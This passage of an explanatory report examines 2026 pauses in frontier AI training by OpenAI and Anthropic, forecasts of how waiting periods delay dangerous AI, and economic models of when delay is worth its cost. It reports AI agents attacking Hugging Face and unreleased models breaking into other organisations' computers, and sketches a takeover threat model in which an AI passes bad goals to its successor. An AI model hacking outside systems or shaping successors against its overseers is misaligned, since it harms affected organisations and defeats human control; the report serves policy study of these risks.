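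OpenAI's first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The company suspended the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, links the delay of the largest run to Astra's skill at hacking and says OpenAI also used the time for more safety tests. OpenAI ended its 11-day September pause on 1 October but, as The Straits Times reports, did not announce this until 23 October.

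Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks in the summer. Its longest delay is to pretraining its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed this by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model weights and make the model behave as intended more reliably. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress in January.

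| Developer and time | What stopped | What continued | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced in August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Smaller training runs and evaluations | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Other work, once OpenAI judged it safe | OpenAI; Rodriguez |
| OpenAI, 11 days, ended 1 October | Training of its most capable models | Tests of its own defences by teams of AI agents | OpenAI, in The Straits Times |
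| Anthropic, several weeks in summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Training in other environments | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research; sales and updates of existing models | Amodei, in Lotz |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research, for 14 days | Safety and security work with the new model; capabilities research with older ones | Amodei, in Tech Trenches |

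Even if OpenAI's two pauses had stopped all its frontier training, the company would have lost 25 days, about 7 per cent of the year. The real loss was probably smaller, because some training continued during the first pause and the company used the second for security work it needed anyway.

ChinaTalk does not count delaying the release of a finished model as a way of pacing AI, because capabilities grow just as fast while companies keep building. OpenAI's recent releases fit this view. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September but had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December. In *AI #197*, thezvi calls the successor the latest frontier model, though he found it less useful in many ways despite being more intelligent.

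Anthropic's hold on full internal deployment of a frontier model comes closer to slowing development itself, because staff who would have used the model in their research have to use an older one. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models internally and commercially.

Nearly all of this record relies on the companies' own statements. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that Amodei does not say in his essay that anyone checks the 14 days or logs which jobs use the new model. The blog still argues that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already told investors in its October prospectus of a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The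 prospectus is good evidence that Anthropic postponed the run, but weaker evidence of how much of the delay was due to safety, since the company might not have been ready to start in November anyway.

### How much later would dangerous AI arrive?

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Lifland (2026) published *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, which estimates how Anthropic's measures would affect the pace of AI. He used a mathematical model from his group, the AI Futures Project, that forecasts how fast AI will improve as it takes over more of the research. In that model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

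Waiting periods have larger effects. Lifland gives them for two milestones:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI that matches the best people at AI research, so that a company could fully automate the work.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) could automate nearly all white-collar work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, describes it as an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

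If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, the wait would postpone the SAR by about two weeks and the TED-AI by about four weeks. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least at first. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the SAR by about two months and the TED-AI by about three and a half to five months.

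In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) did a similar calculation for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Length of each wait | Delay to the SAR (Lifland) | Delay to the TED-AI (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
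| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The two sets of figures agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model, so an error in that model would affect both. Their delay figures may be a little higher than Lifland's because superintelligence comes after the TED-AI, which leaves time for more waits.

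Gould and Bostock compare their result with what Amodei hoped for. In September he wrote that slowing AI by "an extra year or two" before it reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would slow AI by about a third of a year, and Anthropic's present rule would slow it by about a tenth of a year.

### Why a short wait can cost more than a long delay

A simplified example helps to explain why a 60-day wait sets AI development back 126 days, while a 42-day delay to pretraining sets it back two or three. The numbers in the example are hypothetical and come from neither Lifland nor Gould and Bostock.

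Suppose each generation of AI takes 8 units of research to build, and a company starts at 1 unit a month. Each new generation doubles the speed of research once the staff can use it. The first generation takes eight months, the second four, the third two and the fourth one, so the company finishes all four in 15 months.

Now suppose the company must wait two months before it uses each new model for capabilities research. The first generation still takes eight months. During the first wait, the staff continue at the old speed and complete 2 of the 8 units they need for the second generation. The other 6 take three months at 2 units a month. In the next wait they complete 4 units, and the remaining 4 take one month. For the fourth generation, they complete all 8 units during the wait.

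| Generation | Months without a wait | Months with a two-month wait | Delay so far, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Second | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Fourth | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 18 | 3 |

Each two-month wait delays research by only one month, because research continues during the wait at half the speed it would otherwise have reached. The company has to wait after every generation, so the total delay grows to three months.

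More generally, suppose a new model multiplies the speed of research by *k*. A wait of length *w* sets research back by *w* × (1 − 1/*k*), provided the company does not finish the next model before the wait is over. The setback is half the wait if the new model doubles the speed, but only about an eleventh of it if the model makes research 10 per cent faster. Gould and Bostock likewise explain that their result is modest because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

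Longer waits also cause less delay per day of waiting. In Gould and Bostock's figures, each day of a 14-day wait causes about 2.6 days of delay over the whole takeoff, but each day of a 60-day wait causes only 2.1. In the simplified example, doubling the wait to four months would increase the fourth generation's delay from three months to five, not six. By then research is so fast that the company finishes its next model while the last one is still waiting, so the waits partly overlap.

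The pretraining delay sets research back only slightly because it happens once and the company does not lose much by going without the new model. If the formula above applied exactly, a loss of two to three days out of 42 would mean that the new model speeds up research by only about 5 to 8 per cent. Lifland's model is more complicated, but someone who doubted his estimate would have to dispute that small speedup. The same six-week delay would set research back about 14 days if the new model made research one and a half times as fast, and 21 days if it doubled the speed.

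Safety delays have probably slowed AI development only a little, because a company can keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning while a pretraining run waits. Its researchers also keep finding better training methods, so a run that starts six weeks late benefits from six more weeks of ideas. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls this build-up an "algorithmic overhang" and gives it as a reason to restrict the use of new models without also stopping the training of the next ones. The AI Futures Project warns that even under a complete ban on frontier training, companies could generate training data for later use and their staff would keep making models cheaper to run.

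### How reliable are the estimates?

Lifland says that his figures for waiting periods are highly uncertain and represent the middle of wide distributions. His estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait also relies on an assumption he calls generous, that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers only a model that "advances the frontier", so a company with such a rule could avoid some waits by improving its models in steps too small to count.

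The AI Futures Project's model also depends on guesses about how good AI will become at research. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changed one of them. Researchers need to judge which results from small experiments will carry over to a large training run, and which of those results are of real value outside the tests. The second skill is harder to measure, and so harder to train into an AI. In the model, AI improves at both skills by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. When ronbodkin assumed that the second skill improved by only 0.5 standard deviations, the forecast for the TED-AI moved from June 2027 to February 2029.

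That is a change of 20 months, far more than any of the delays Lifland estimated. His estimates could still be right, because a forecast can be wrong about when something will happen and right about how far a delay would move it. But if AI speeds up research less than the AI Futures Project expects, each new model gives a company less of an advantage, and waiting for it sets the company back less. The group notes that restricting the use of new models has larger effects if takeoff is fast. Such a rule would conveniently slow AI most when AI was improving most quickly, but anyone who doubts the fast forecast should expect even shorter delays than Lifland does.

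Others who take the risk seriously disagree about the forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi disagrees with the AI Futures Project, putting the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50 per cent, and stresses that small changes in acceleration can dramatically change when something happens. According to ronbodkin, the AI Futures Project's median date for TED-AI is July 2027. A 60-to-90-day wait would move that date to around the end of the year, while the pretraining delay would leave it in the same month. Neither shift is large compared with the disagreement about the date.

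### Is six weeks a long time?

Amodei was talking about competition when he called the pretraining delay "very substantial", so Lifland's estimate does not refute him. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it in a six-week delay. Six weeks is also about an eighth to a quarter of the American lead over China, which Amodei puts at six to 12 months, according to Mathur.

Lifland was estimating when AI would first become dangerous. A company that pauses can fall well behind its rivals without changing that date much. The pause might not change the date at all if a rival that never paused would have built dangerous AI first.

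The two men also seem to disagree about how much of the lost time Anthropic can recover. Amodei expects smaller-scale research to make up only part of the six weeks, while in Lifland's model the company makes up about 95 per cent. Both could be right if Amodei means the next model and Lifland means later milestones. The next Claude might arrive almost six weeks late, while methods researchers develop during the delay might bring later models almost back to schedule.

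A chemist waiting to use the next Claude in her research could lose most of the six weeks, even if AI in general is hardly delayed. A forecast of two to three days is therefore a poor measure of how long the postponement delays her, though it is a better measure of how little extra time the world as a whole has gained.

Investors did not appear to see the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the news came out, according to the blog Tech Trenches. The blog acknowledges that the essay's contribution is unclear, because the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy the shares.

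### Computing power moved to safety

A developer can also slow its capabilities research by giving it less computing power. OpenAI has said it is shifting 5 to 10 per cent of its computing power to safety work. If OpenAI takes that computing power from serving customers, however, the shift does not directly slow capabilities research.

Suppose instead that all of it comes from capabilities research. In their models, ronbodkin and the AI Futures Project both assume that computing power grows by about 180 per cent a year, nearly tripling. At that rate a company would replace a 5 per cent loss in about 18 days and a 10 per cent loss in about 37. If capabilities research used only half of the company's computing power, the same shift would take 10 to 20 per cent of that research's computing power, which would take between five and eleven weeks to replace.

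These figures describe how far the supply of computing power would fall behind. Progress would probably fall behind by less, because it also depends on ideas and data, and the people who produce them would still be there. Similarly, ChinaTalk argues of American companies as a whole that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gives up even a large share of its computing power loses less ground than one might expect.

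The AI Futures Project has proposed much larger shifts. One of its plans would legally require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capabilities. The safety requirement would start at about 5 per cent, low enough that little would go wrong even if companies in effect spent it all on capabilities. OpenAI's shift is closer to that starting level than to the final 25 per cent.

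Outsiders cannot easily tell whether computing power has really moved from capabilities research to safety research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two. In its modelling, it assumes that the 25 per cent set aside for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent spent on them directly. If the same ratio held at OpenAI, about a fifth of the computing power it moved would still help to make its models more capable. The group proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, with a few exceptions. A company would then have little reason to present capabilities research as safety work, because its competitors would benefit too.

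### Is a slowdown visible?

The delays of 2026 do not seem to have slowed AI a great deal. Neither the best public models nor the best internal models show a slowdown on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model.

The newest evidence comes from METR, which studied AI research inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and reported on 5 November. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Tech Trenches reports that METR attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. The blog adds that the finding concerns well-specified tasks and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative,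 so outsiders cannot fully check it.

thezvi grants that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Including Anthropic's internal models makes the acceleration clear and raises the estimate to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

This shows that progress did not collapse, but it cannot show how much the pauses slowed development. METR finished its study on 29 October, before Anthropic's longest delay had affected progress. The company had planned to begin pretraining in November, and any loss will appear only when it finishes the model.

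The earlier pauses do fall within the period, but nobody knows how fast AI would have advanced without them. If progress would otherwise have been 2.2 times as fast as before and the pauses reduced this to 2, the trend would still show progress doubling in speed. More computing power, better methods and AI's help with research all speed up progress at the same time, so a loss of a few weeks could easily go unnoticed.

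The measurements are also too imprecise to detect such delays. If none of the time lost to a six-week delay were made up, a year's progress would fall by about 12 per cent, and a doubling of speed would become about 1.8 times the original speed. That difference is well within METR's range of uncertainty. If Lifland is right that the delay sets progress back by two or three days, the loss is less than 1 per cent of a year's progress.

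Another problem is that an index of released models records when the public gets a model. If a developer withholds a finished model for three months, the public trend is flat for those months even if research inside the company has accelerated. A company that postpones pretraining, on the other hand, can keep releasing models it has already trained, as Anthropic did in November, so the public trend keeps rising for a while after development has slowed.

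According to thezvi, OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its base models has changed over time and proposed using this to help pace frontier development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. Regular figures for unreleased base models would track the research more closely and could reveal a gap in pretraining that a developer's public releases would hide. They would not reveal a pause in reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's in August.

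## When is a delay worth what it costs?

Anyone who decides whether the public may have a new product can err by allowing a harmful one or by withholding a useful one. Stricter rules let fewer harmful products through but delay more useful ones. The harm from a bad release is usually easier to see. Doctors can name the patients a drug injured, and the official who approved it has to answer for it, but nobody can say which patients would have lived if a good drug had arrived two years earlier. Drug regulators therefore have reason to be too cautious. A company deciding when to release its own AI also fears blame for an accident, but it loses money while it waits, so it may release the AI too early.

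### Measuring both errors for drugs

Nobody has measured both errors for AI, but economists have tried to for drugs. Before 1962, an American company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it after a set time if the agency did not object. A 1962 law ended this approval by default and also required evidence that the drug worked.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated what the 1962 law had cost patients. He used earlier data to work out how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market, then projected that relationship forward. The projection implied that companies would have gone on introducing about 40 new compounds a year, but they introduced about 16. Peltzman used sales and prices to estimate how much buyers gained from new drugs beyond what they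 paid. He then weighed the loss of those gains against the money patients no longer wasted on useless drugs, judging waste partly by whether a drug's sales held up once doctors had experience with it. He found little reduction in waste after 1962, and put the net loss to consumers at roughly 6 per cent of drug spending.

Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and had also fallen abroad. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain during the 1960s. This suggests that the stricter American rules roughly doubled the cost of a new drug but were not the only cause of the decline. Peltzman's method could also count sales of ineffective drugs as a benefit to patients,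 because sales are a weak test of whether a drug works. When the FDA reviewed 3,443 products it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it found 1,051 of them ineffective, although doctors had prescribed many of them for years.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated how much sooner drugs reached the market and what the earlier sales were worth to patients and companies. They put the gain at $14 billion to $31 billion, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm at 56,000 years of life at most, even when they blamed faster review for all the damage done by drugs that were submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons. Faster review therefore looks clearly worthwhile,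 though the life-years gained were converted from dollars rather than measured from patients' survival. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues also reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, but the FDA disputed their data.

The 1992 reform is better evidence for hiring more reviewers than for lowering the standard of review. An AI developer could likewise shorten a delay by paying for more testers. But the FDA could withdraw a harmful drug after some patients had been hurt, which limited the harm from a mistaken approval. A comparison of life-years gained and lost would be very different if one mistaken approval could kill everyone.

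### People who die while the world waits

The moral case against delay is that an earlier cure would save people who will otherwise die. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths, in which case delaying it by a week could result in more than a million deaths. The critics who argue that safety delays would hold back cancer cures are making a more modest version of this argument.

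People die when a cure is delayed, but delaying one model does not necessarily delay a cure by the same amount. If promising compounds are already waiting for clinical trials, patients may lose nothing. Most models that developers held back in 2026 were also far from being able to end disease.

Defenders of delay reply that waiting postpones the benefits of AI, whereas a catastrophe would forfeit them for good. Bostrom (2003) made an early version of this argument in *Astronomical Waste*. He argued that each year of delay in developing advanced technology loses a vast number of happy lives that a civilisation spread through space could have supported. Yet he concluded that people who want to maximise total welfare should maximise safety, not speed. Because such a civilisation could last more than a billion years, he reasoned, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth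 more than ten million years of delay.

In 2026 Bostrom counted only the people already alive, and the answer changed. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. An average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, average life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A person who could only choose between launching it now and never launching it would then gain expected years of life from launching if

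$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

That figure is a break-even point for expected lifespan, and it depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a break-even risk of 33 per cent. The choice between now and never also leaves out the option most people would prefer, waiting until the risk is lower.

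### How long is it worth waiting?

Waiting another year is worthwhile if the safety work done in that year prevents more expected harm than the delay causes. For someone who wants to maximise the expected lifespan of people now alive, that work must cut the chance of disaster by more than about *m* × (1 − *P*), where *m* is the share of people who die in a year and *P* is the chance that a launch would end in disaster. If *P* is 50 per cent and *m* is 2.5 per cent, the cut must be more than about 1.25 percentage points.

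A simplified calculation shows how sensitive the answer is to its assumptions. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent, the death rate stays constant until launch and a successful launch gives everyone 1,400 years of life. The table uses two annual death rates. Bostrom uses 2.5 per cent because he spreads deaths evenly over the 40 years an average person has left. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, prefers 0.75 per cent, the share of the world's population that now dies each year. Neither author gives the waiting times in the table, which come from a fuller version of the rule above that also counts the years people live while they wait.

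| Relative fall in risk for each year of waiting | Best wait at a 2.5 per cent death rate | Best wait at a 0.75 per cent death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | None | 26 years |
| 10 per cent | 9 years | 20 years |
| 50 per cent | 4 years | 6 years |
| 90 per cent | 20 months | 27 months |

At Bostrom's death rate, the best wait is longest when safety work moves at an intermediate speed, as Bostrom also found. It is short when progress is very slow, because waiting then achieves too little, and when progress is very fast, because the launch soon becomes safe. At Carlsmith's lower death rate, fewer people die during a wait, but the longest waits in the right-hand column are too long because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

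Several other assumptions shift Bostrom's answer:

- A person who cares less about distant years should wait longer, because centuries of extra life count for less. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, the same impatience can favour launching sooner.
- Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Allowing for this caution lengthens the wait.
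- Old and sick people gain from an earlier launch, since they may not survive a long wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore shortens it.
- If seventy years is already a full life, the young have more to lose from an early launch and superintelligence has less to offer. This view lengthens the wait, but Bostrom rejects it.
- An anti-ageing treatment that arrived without superintelligence would make it much cheaper to wait.

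In many of his scenarios, Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He assumes that safety research speeds up greatly once researchers can study the actual system. It moves fastest for perhaps weeks or months, then more slowly for about a year, after which the easy gains run out. Under this assumption, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. In another model, the developer tests the system each time its risk has fallen by another fifth, launching early if it keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. This works better than fixing the launch date in advance, provided the people in charge act on the test results.

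This is close to the narrow form of the release principle. But Bostrom's models assume that the disaster happens at launch, so researchers can study the finished system without risking a disaster. The incidents of 2026, in which unreleased models broke into other organisations' computers, make that assumption doubtful. If a model can cause a catastrophe from inside the laboratory, there is much less reason to hurry to build it.

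In the preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he set aside analysis that would give weight to future generations. Carlsmith considers ignoring them "a morally glaring omission". In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, published in March 2026, Carlsmith uses a rough figure of 0.1 per cent a year for the risk that nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or another non-AI disaster destroys civilisation. Superintelligence might remove that risk, so delaying it could also harm future people. Even so, he calculates that a year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

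Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, had reached a less cautious conclusion about humanity as a whole. In his model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe transition is growing proportionally faster than other dangers are reducing humanity's chance of survival. He was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few per cent. Whether it is rational depends on how fast safety work would reduce the remaining risk, as Carlsmith's figures show.

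### Growth, extinction and learning

The economist Charles Jones also weighs the benefits of AI against extinction, but starts from income. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), AI raises growth and carries a constant yearly risk of ending humanity. Society should keep using it as long as

$$\frac{g}{\delta} > v,$$

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly extinction risk and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and life matters more, so *v* rises until it is time to stop.

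In Jones's example, AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year and an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, and a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption. Under one standard assumption about how people value extra income, society runs the AI for 40 years and accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, society stops after four or five years and accepts a risk of about 4 per cent. The recommendation depends mostly on how much people still value extra income once they are rich, which economists cannot settle by studying AI. Bostrom notes that society should accept much more risk in Jones's model if AI also reduces death rates, because it is then risking lives to save lives.

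Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) examines how fast businesses should adopt a new technology whose dangers are still unknown. Early adoption raises productivity, but if the technology turns out to be harmful, some adopters cannot easily go back. Waiting lets society learn more before it commits. Adoption should therefore be gradual, speeding up as long as the evidence remains favorable. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly than a slower-growing one.

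This result depends on people being able to learn about the danger without adopting the technology themselves, but developers who defend iterative deployment believe that some failures become visible only in real use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites work by Joshua Gans which finds that faster adoption is generally better when people learn by adopting the technology. Whether a release should wait therefore depends partly on what kind of danger the developer is looking for. Laboratory tests can show whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen, but finding out how a chatbot affects users' friendships may require many people to use it.

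### Is a pause worth more early or late?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published that paper and two others using the same model of AI development in November 2026. The model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). In the basic scenario, which comes from the AI Futures Project, this period takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

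Danger has two sources in this model. Training a stronger AI is dangerous because nobody yet knows how it will behave, and keeping a dangerous AI in use carries a risk every month. A pause stops the danger from training but not the danger from use. Meanwhile, researchers learn things that make the current model and every later one safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the value of a month of pause as

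$$v = mA - w.$$

Here *m* is the protection that a month of safety research adds, *A* is the total danger still ahead, and *w* is the danger of keeping the current model in use for another month. The formula assumes that after the pause, the company moves through the same levels of capability at the same speed as it would have without the pause.

At the start of the 18 months, all the danger lies ahead and the current model is fairly safe, so a month of research removes far more danger than a month of waiting adds. In Gan's figures, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.002, which gives a value of 0.117. These numbers measure accumulated danger, not probability. A one-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 per cent.

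Later, less danger remains for the research to prevent, and the current model becomes much more dangerous to keep in use. The two sides of the formula are equal at month 15.9. After that, a pause increases the risk, because another month with the dangerous model does more harm than a month of research can prevent. This result would change if the company could safely shut the model away during the pause, since *w* would then be small.

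A pause is worth more if the company spends it on safety research. Gan compares three uses of computing power:

| What happens during the pause | Speed of safety learning | Value of a month at the start | When a pause stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research keeps its usual 5 per cent of computing power | Normal | 0.117 | Month 15.9 |
| Safety research also gets the computing power from capabilities research | 2.16 times normal | 0.255 | Month 16.7 |
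| All computing power serves customers | Half of normal | About 0.06 | Month 14.8 |

The company learns something even during the last of these pauses, because Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power. A developer learns partly by studying models already in use. If it learned nothing from safety research, the value of a month would be −*w*, and the pause would only prolong the danger.

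These scenarios are calibrated using judgement rather than measurement. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, a figure based on the AI Futures Project's judgement of what a strict safety regime could achieve. The 75 per cent is also a judgement, and it is high compared with others Gan mentions. One group of forecasters put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers found median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent.

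The advantage of pausing early also depends on early research remaining useful. When Gan assumed that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and that half of early knowledge no longer applies to the final models, the best time to start a 12-month pause moved from the beginning to month 9.2. The later pause reduced the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, a modest improvement on the 44.8 points from an immediate pause.

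Bostrom prefers a late pause because he expects researchers to make most safety progress once they have the finished system, which is a stronger version of the same idea. A developer could check which assumption is more realistic by testing how many of the safety methods it designed for one model still work on the next.

### Who gives up what?

Customers also lose out from a pause. Gan considers a company that must keep the monthly danger below a fixed limit and reach each level of capability no more than a year late. In one plan, it puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then resumes development. Even if safety research is only 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, this plan keeps the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent. But customers get nothing for the first 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of service. If a regulator could be sure that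 safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a different plan would reduce that loss to about 4 per cent, so customers would benefit from better evidence about safety research.

Safety research can also expand without delaying capabilities research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service, and the company uses the freed computing power for safety research, most of it early. Every new capability still arrives on time, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. It is better to take the computing power from customers if more than 63.5 per cent of all the company's computing power can serve them once development is finished, because finishing late would then postpone a lot of service. Otherwise, it is better to slow capabilities research.

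Competition makes it harder for a company to pause even when a pause would benefit everyone. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three companies race for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins them all. Each company counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, but gets the full benefit of arriving sooner. They finish in 18 months when they race. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 4 per cent. One company that slowed down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would only partly follow.

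Gan assumed the 18 months by setting the strength of the competition so that the companies would choose that speed. The 69 months is a result, but it is not the best pace for society because it leaves out the losses to customers who wait and to any patients a better model would have helped.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about rivals, at least in principle. Suppose a country believes that the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if it rushes to build superintelligence, 60 per cent if its rival gets there first, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. It will want to rush if the rival rushes, but go slowly if the rival does. Each side then needs confidence that the other will go slowly more than it needs a way to punish cheating. Cooperation fails if one side does not believe in the danger, because that side will rush whatever the other does.

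### Time for what?

Delay can help only if someone uses the time to reduce the danger. Carlsmith's basic case for restraint is that safety work takes time, and a developer that doesn't have enough of it before building the next model may not get another chance. Human safety researchers are few and slow, so if they had to do all the work on a hard problem, the world might need a very long pause. He would rather have AI do much of the safety research, so a pause must leave researchers with capable models and plenty of computing power. A ban on all AI development could stop the safety research it was meant to allow time for.

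Other uses of the time need longer pauses. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, want to make people more intelligent first so that they can work out how to build it safely. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it involves changing human brains. Another possibility is to copy a human mind into a computer, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on that.

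A pause may not last that long. Governments can monitor data centres and chip supplies, but they can hardly stop people from finding better training methods. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. He therefore thinks an international pause could work for at least a few years, and he expects those years to be the most useful for safety research.

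Bostrom lists ways in which even a short pause could go wrong. Badly written rules could lead companies to fill in forms instead of reducing risk. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to accept a later pause when it was needed.

Carlsmith would rather let developers take each new step once they meet a safety standard than impose a single long pause. He also criticises advocates who would pause AI until someone could formally prove it safe, or who think a 1 per cent risk justifies a pause however slowly that risk is falling. Whether to continue a pause should depend on what the next month of work is likely to achieve but, as Gan points out, nobody has yet measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

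## Where should the line between research and deployment be drawn?

The release principle allows research to continue but requires deployment to wait, so a developer that follows it has to decide where one ends and the other begins. People have proposed at least five places to draw the line. Four are stages in a model's life cycle. The fifth, a capability threshold, determines which models a rule applies to, so a law could combine it with any of the others.

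| Line | Research it leaves free | Main harm it misses | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | Everything inside the company | Accidents, theft and misuse before release | Anyone |
| Internal deployment | Training and contained tests | Escapes during tests; theft of the weights | Evaluators inside the company |
| Use of a model to build its successor | Safety research, science and other internal work | Accidents and misuse in the permitted work | Evaluators who can see how staff use the model |
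| Start of pretraining | All work on existing models | Danger from improving those models | Evaluators; auditors of computing power |
| Capability threshold | Everything below the threshold | Dangerous abilities the measurement does not detect | Anyone able to repeat the measurement |

None of these has become standard. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows how "pacing" AI would work and predicts that policymakers will adopt a flawed version unless someone develops a better one first.

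### General release

Anyone can see whether a model is on sale, so a rule about general release is the easiest to check. Several laws already apply at release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before they release a frontier model, and New York's RAISE Act will require the same from the start of 2027. In AI Futures Notes, Eli Lifland, the forecaster who estimated the effects of Anthropic's delays, lists both laws among the policies that worry him because they could delay a release while internal use continues.

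Lifland is concerned about an AI that takes over the world for goals no human has, or on behalf of a few people. He expects either takeover to begin inside a company:

1. Staff put a new AI to work on AI research, and it builds a more capable successor.
2. The first AI shapes the successor's goals. If its own goals are bad, the successor's probably will be too.
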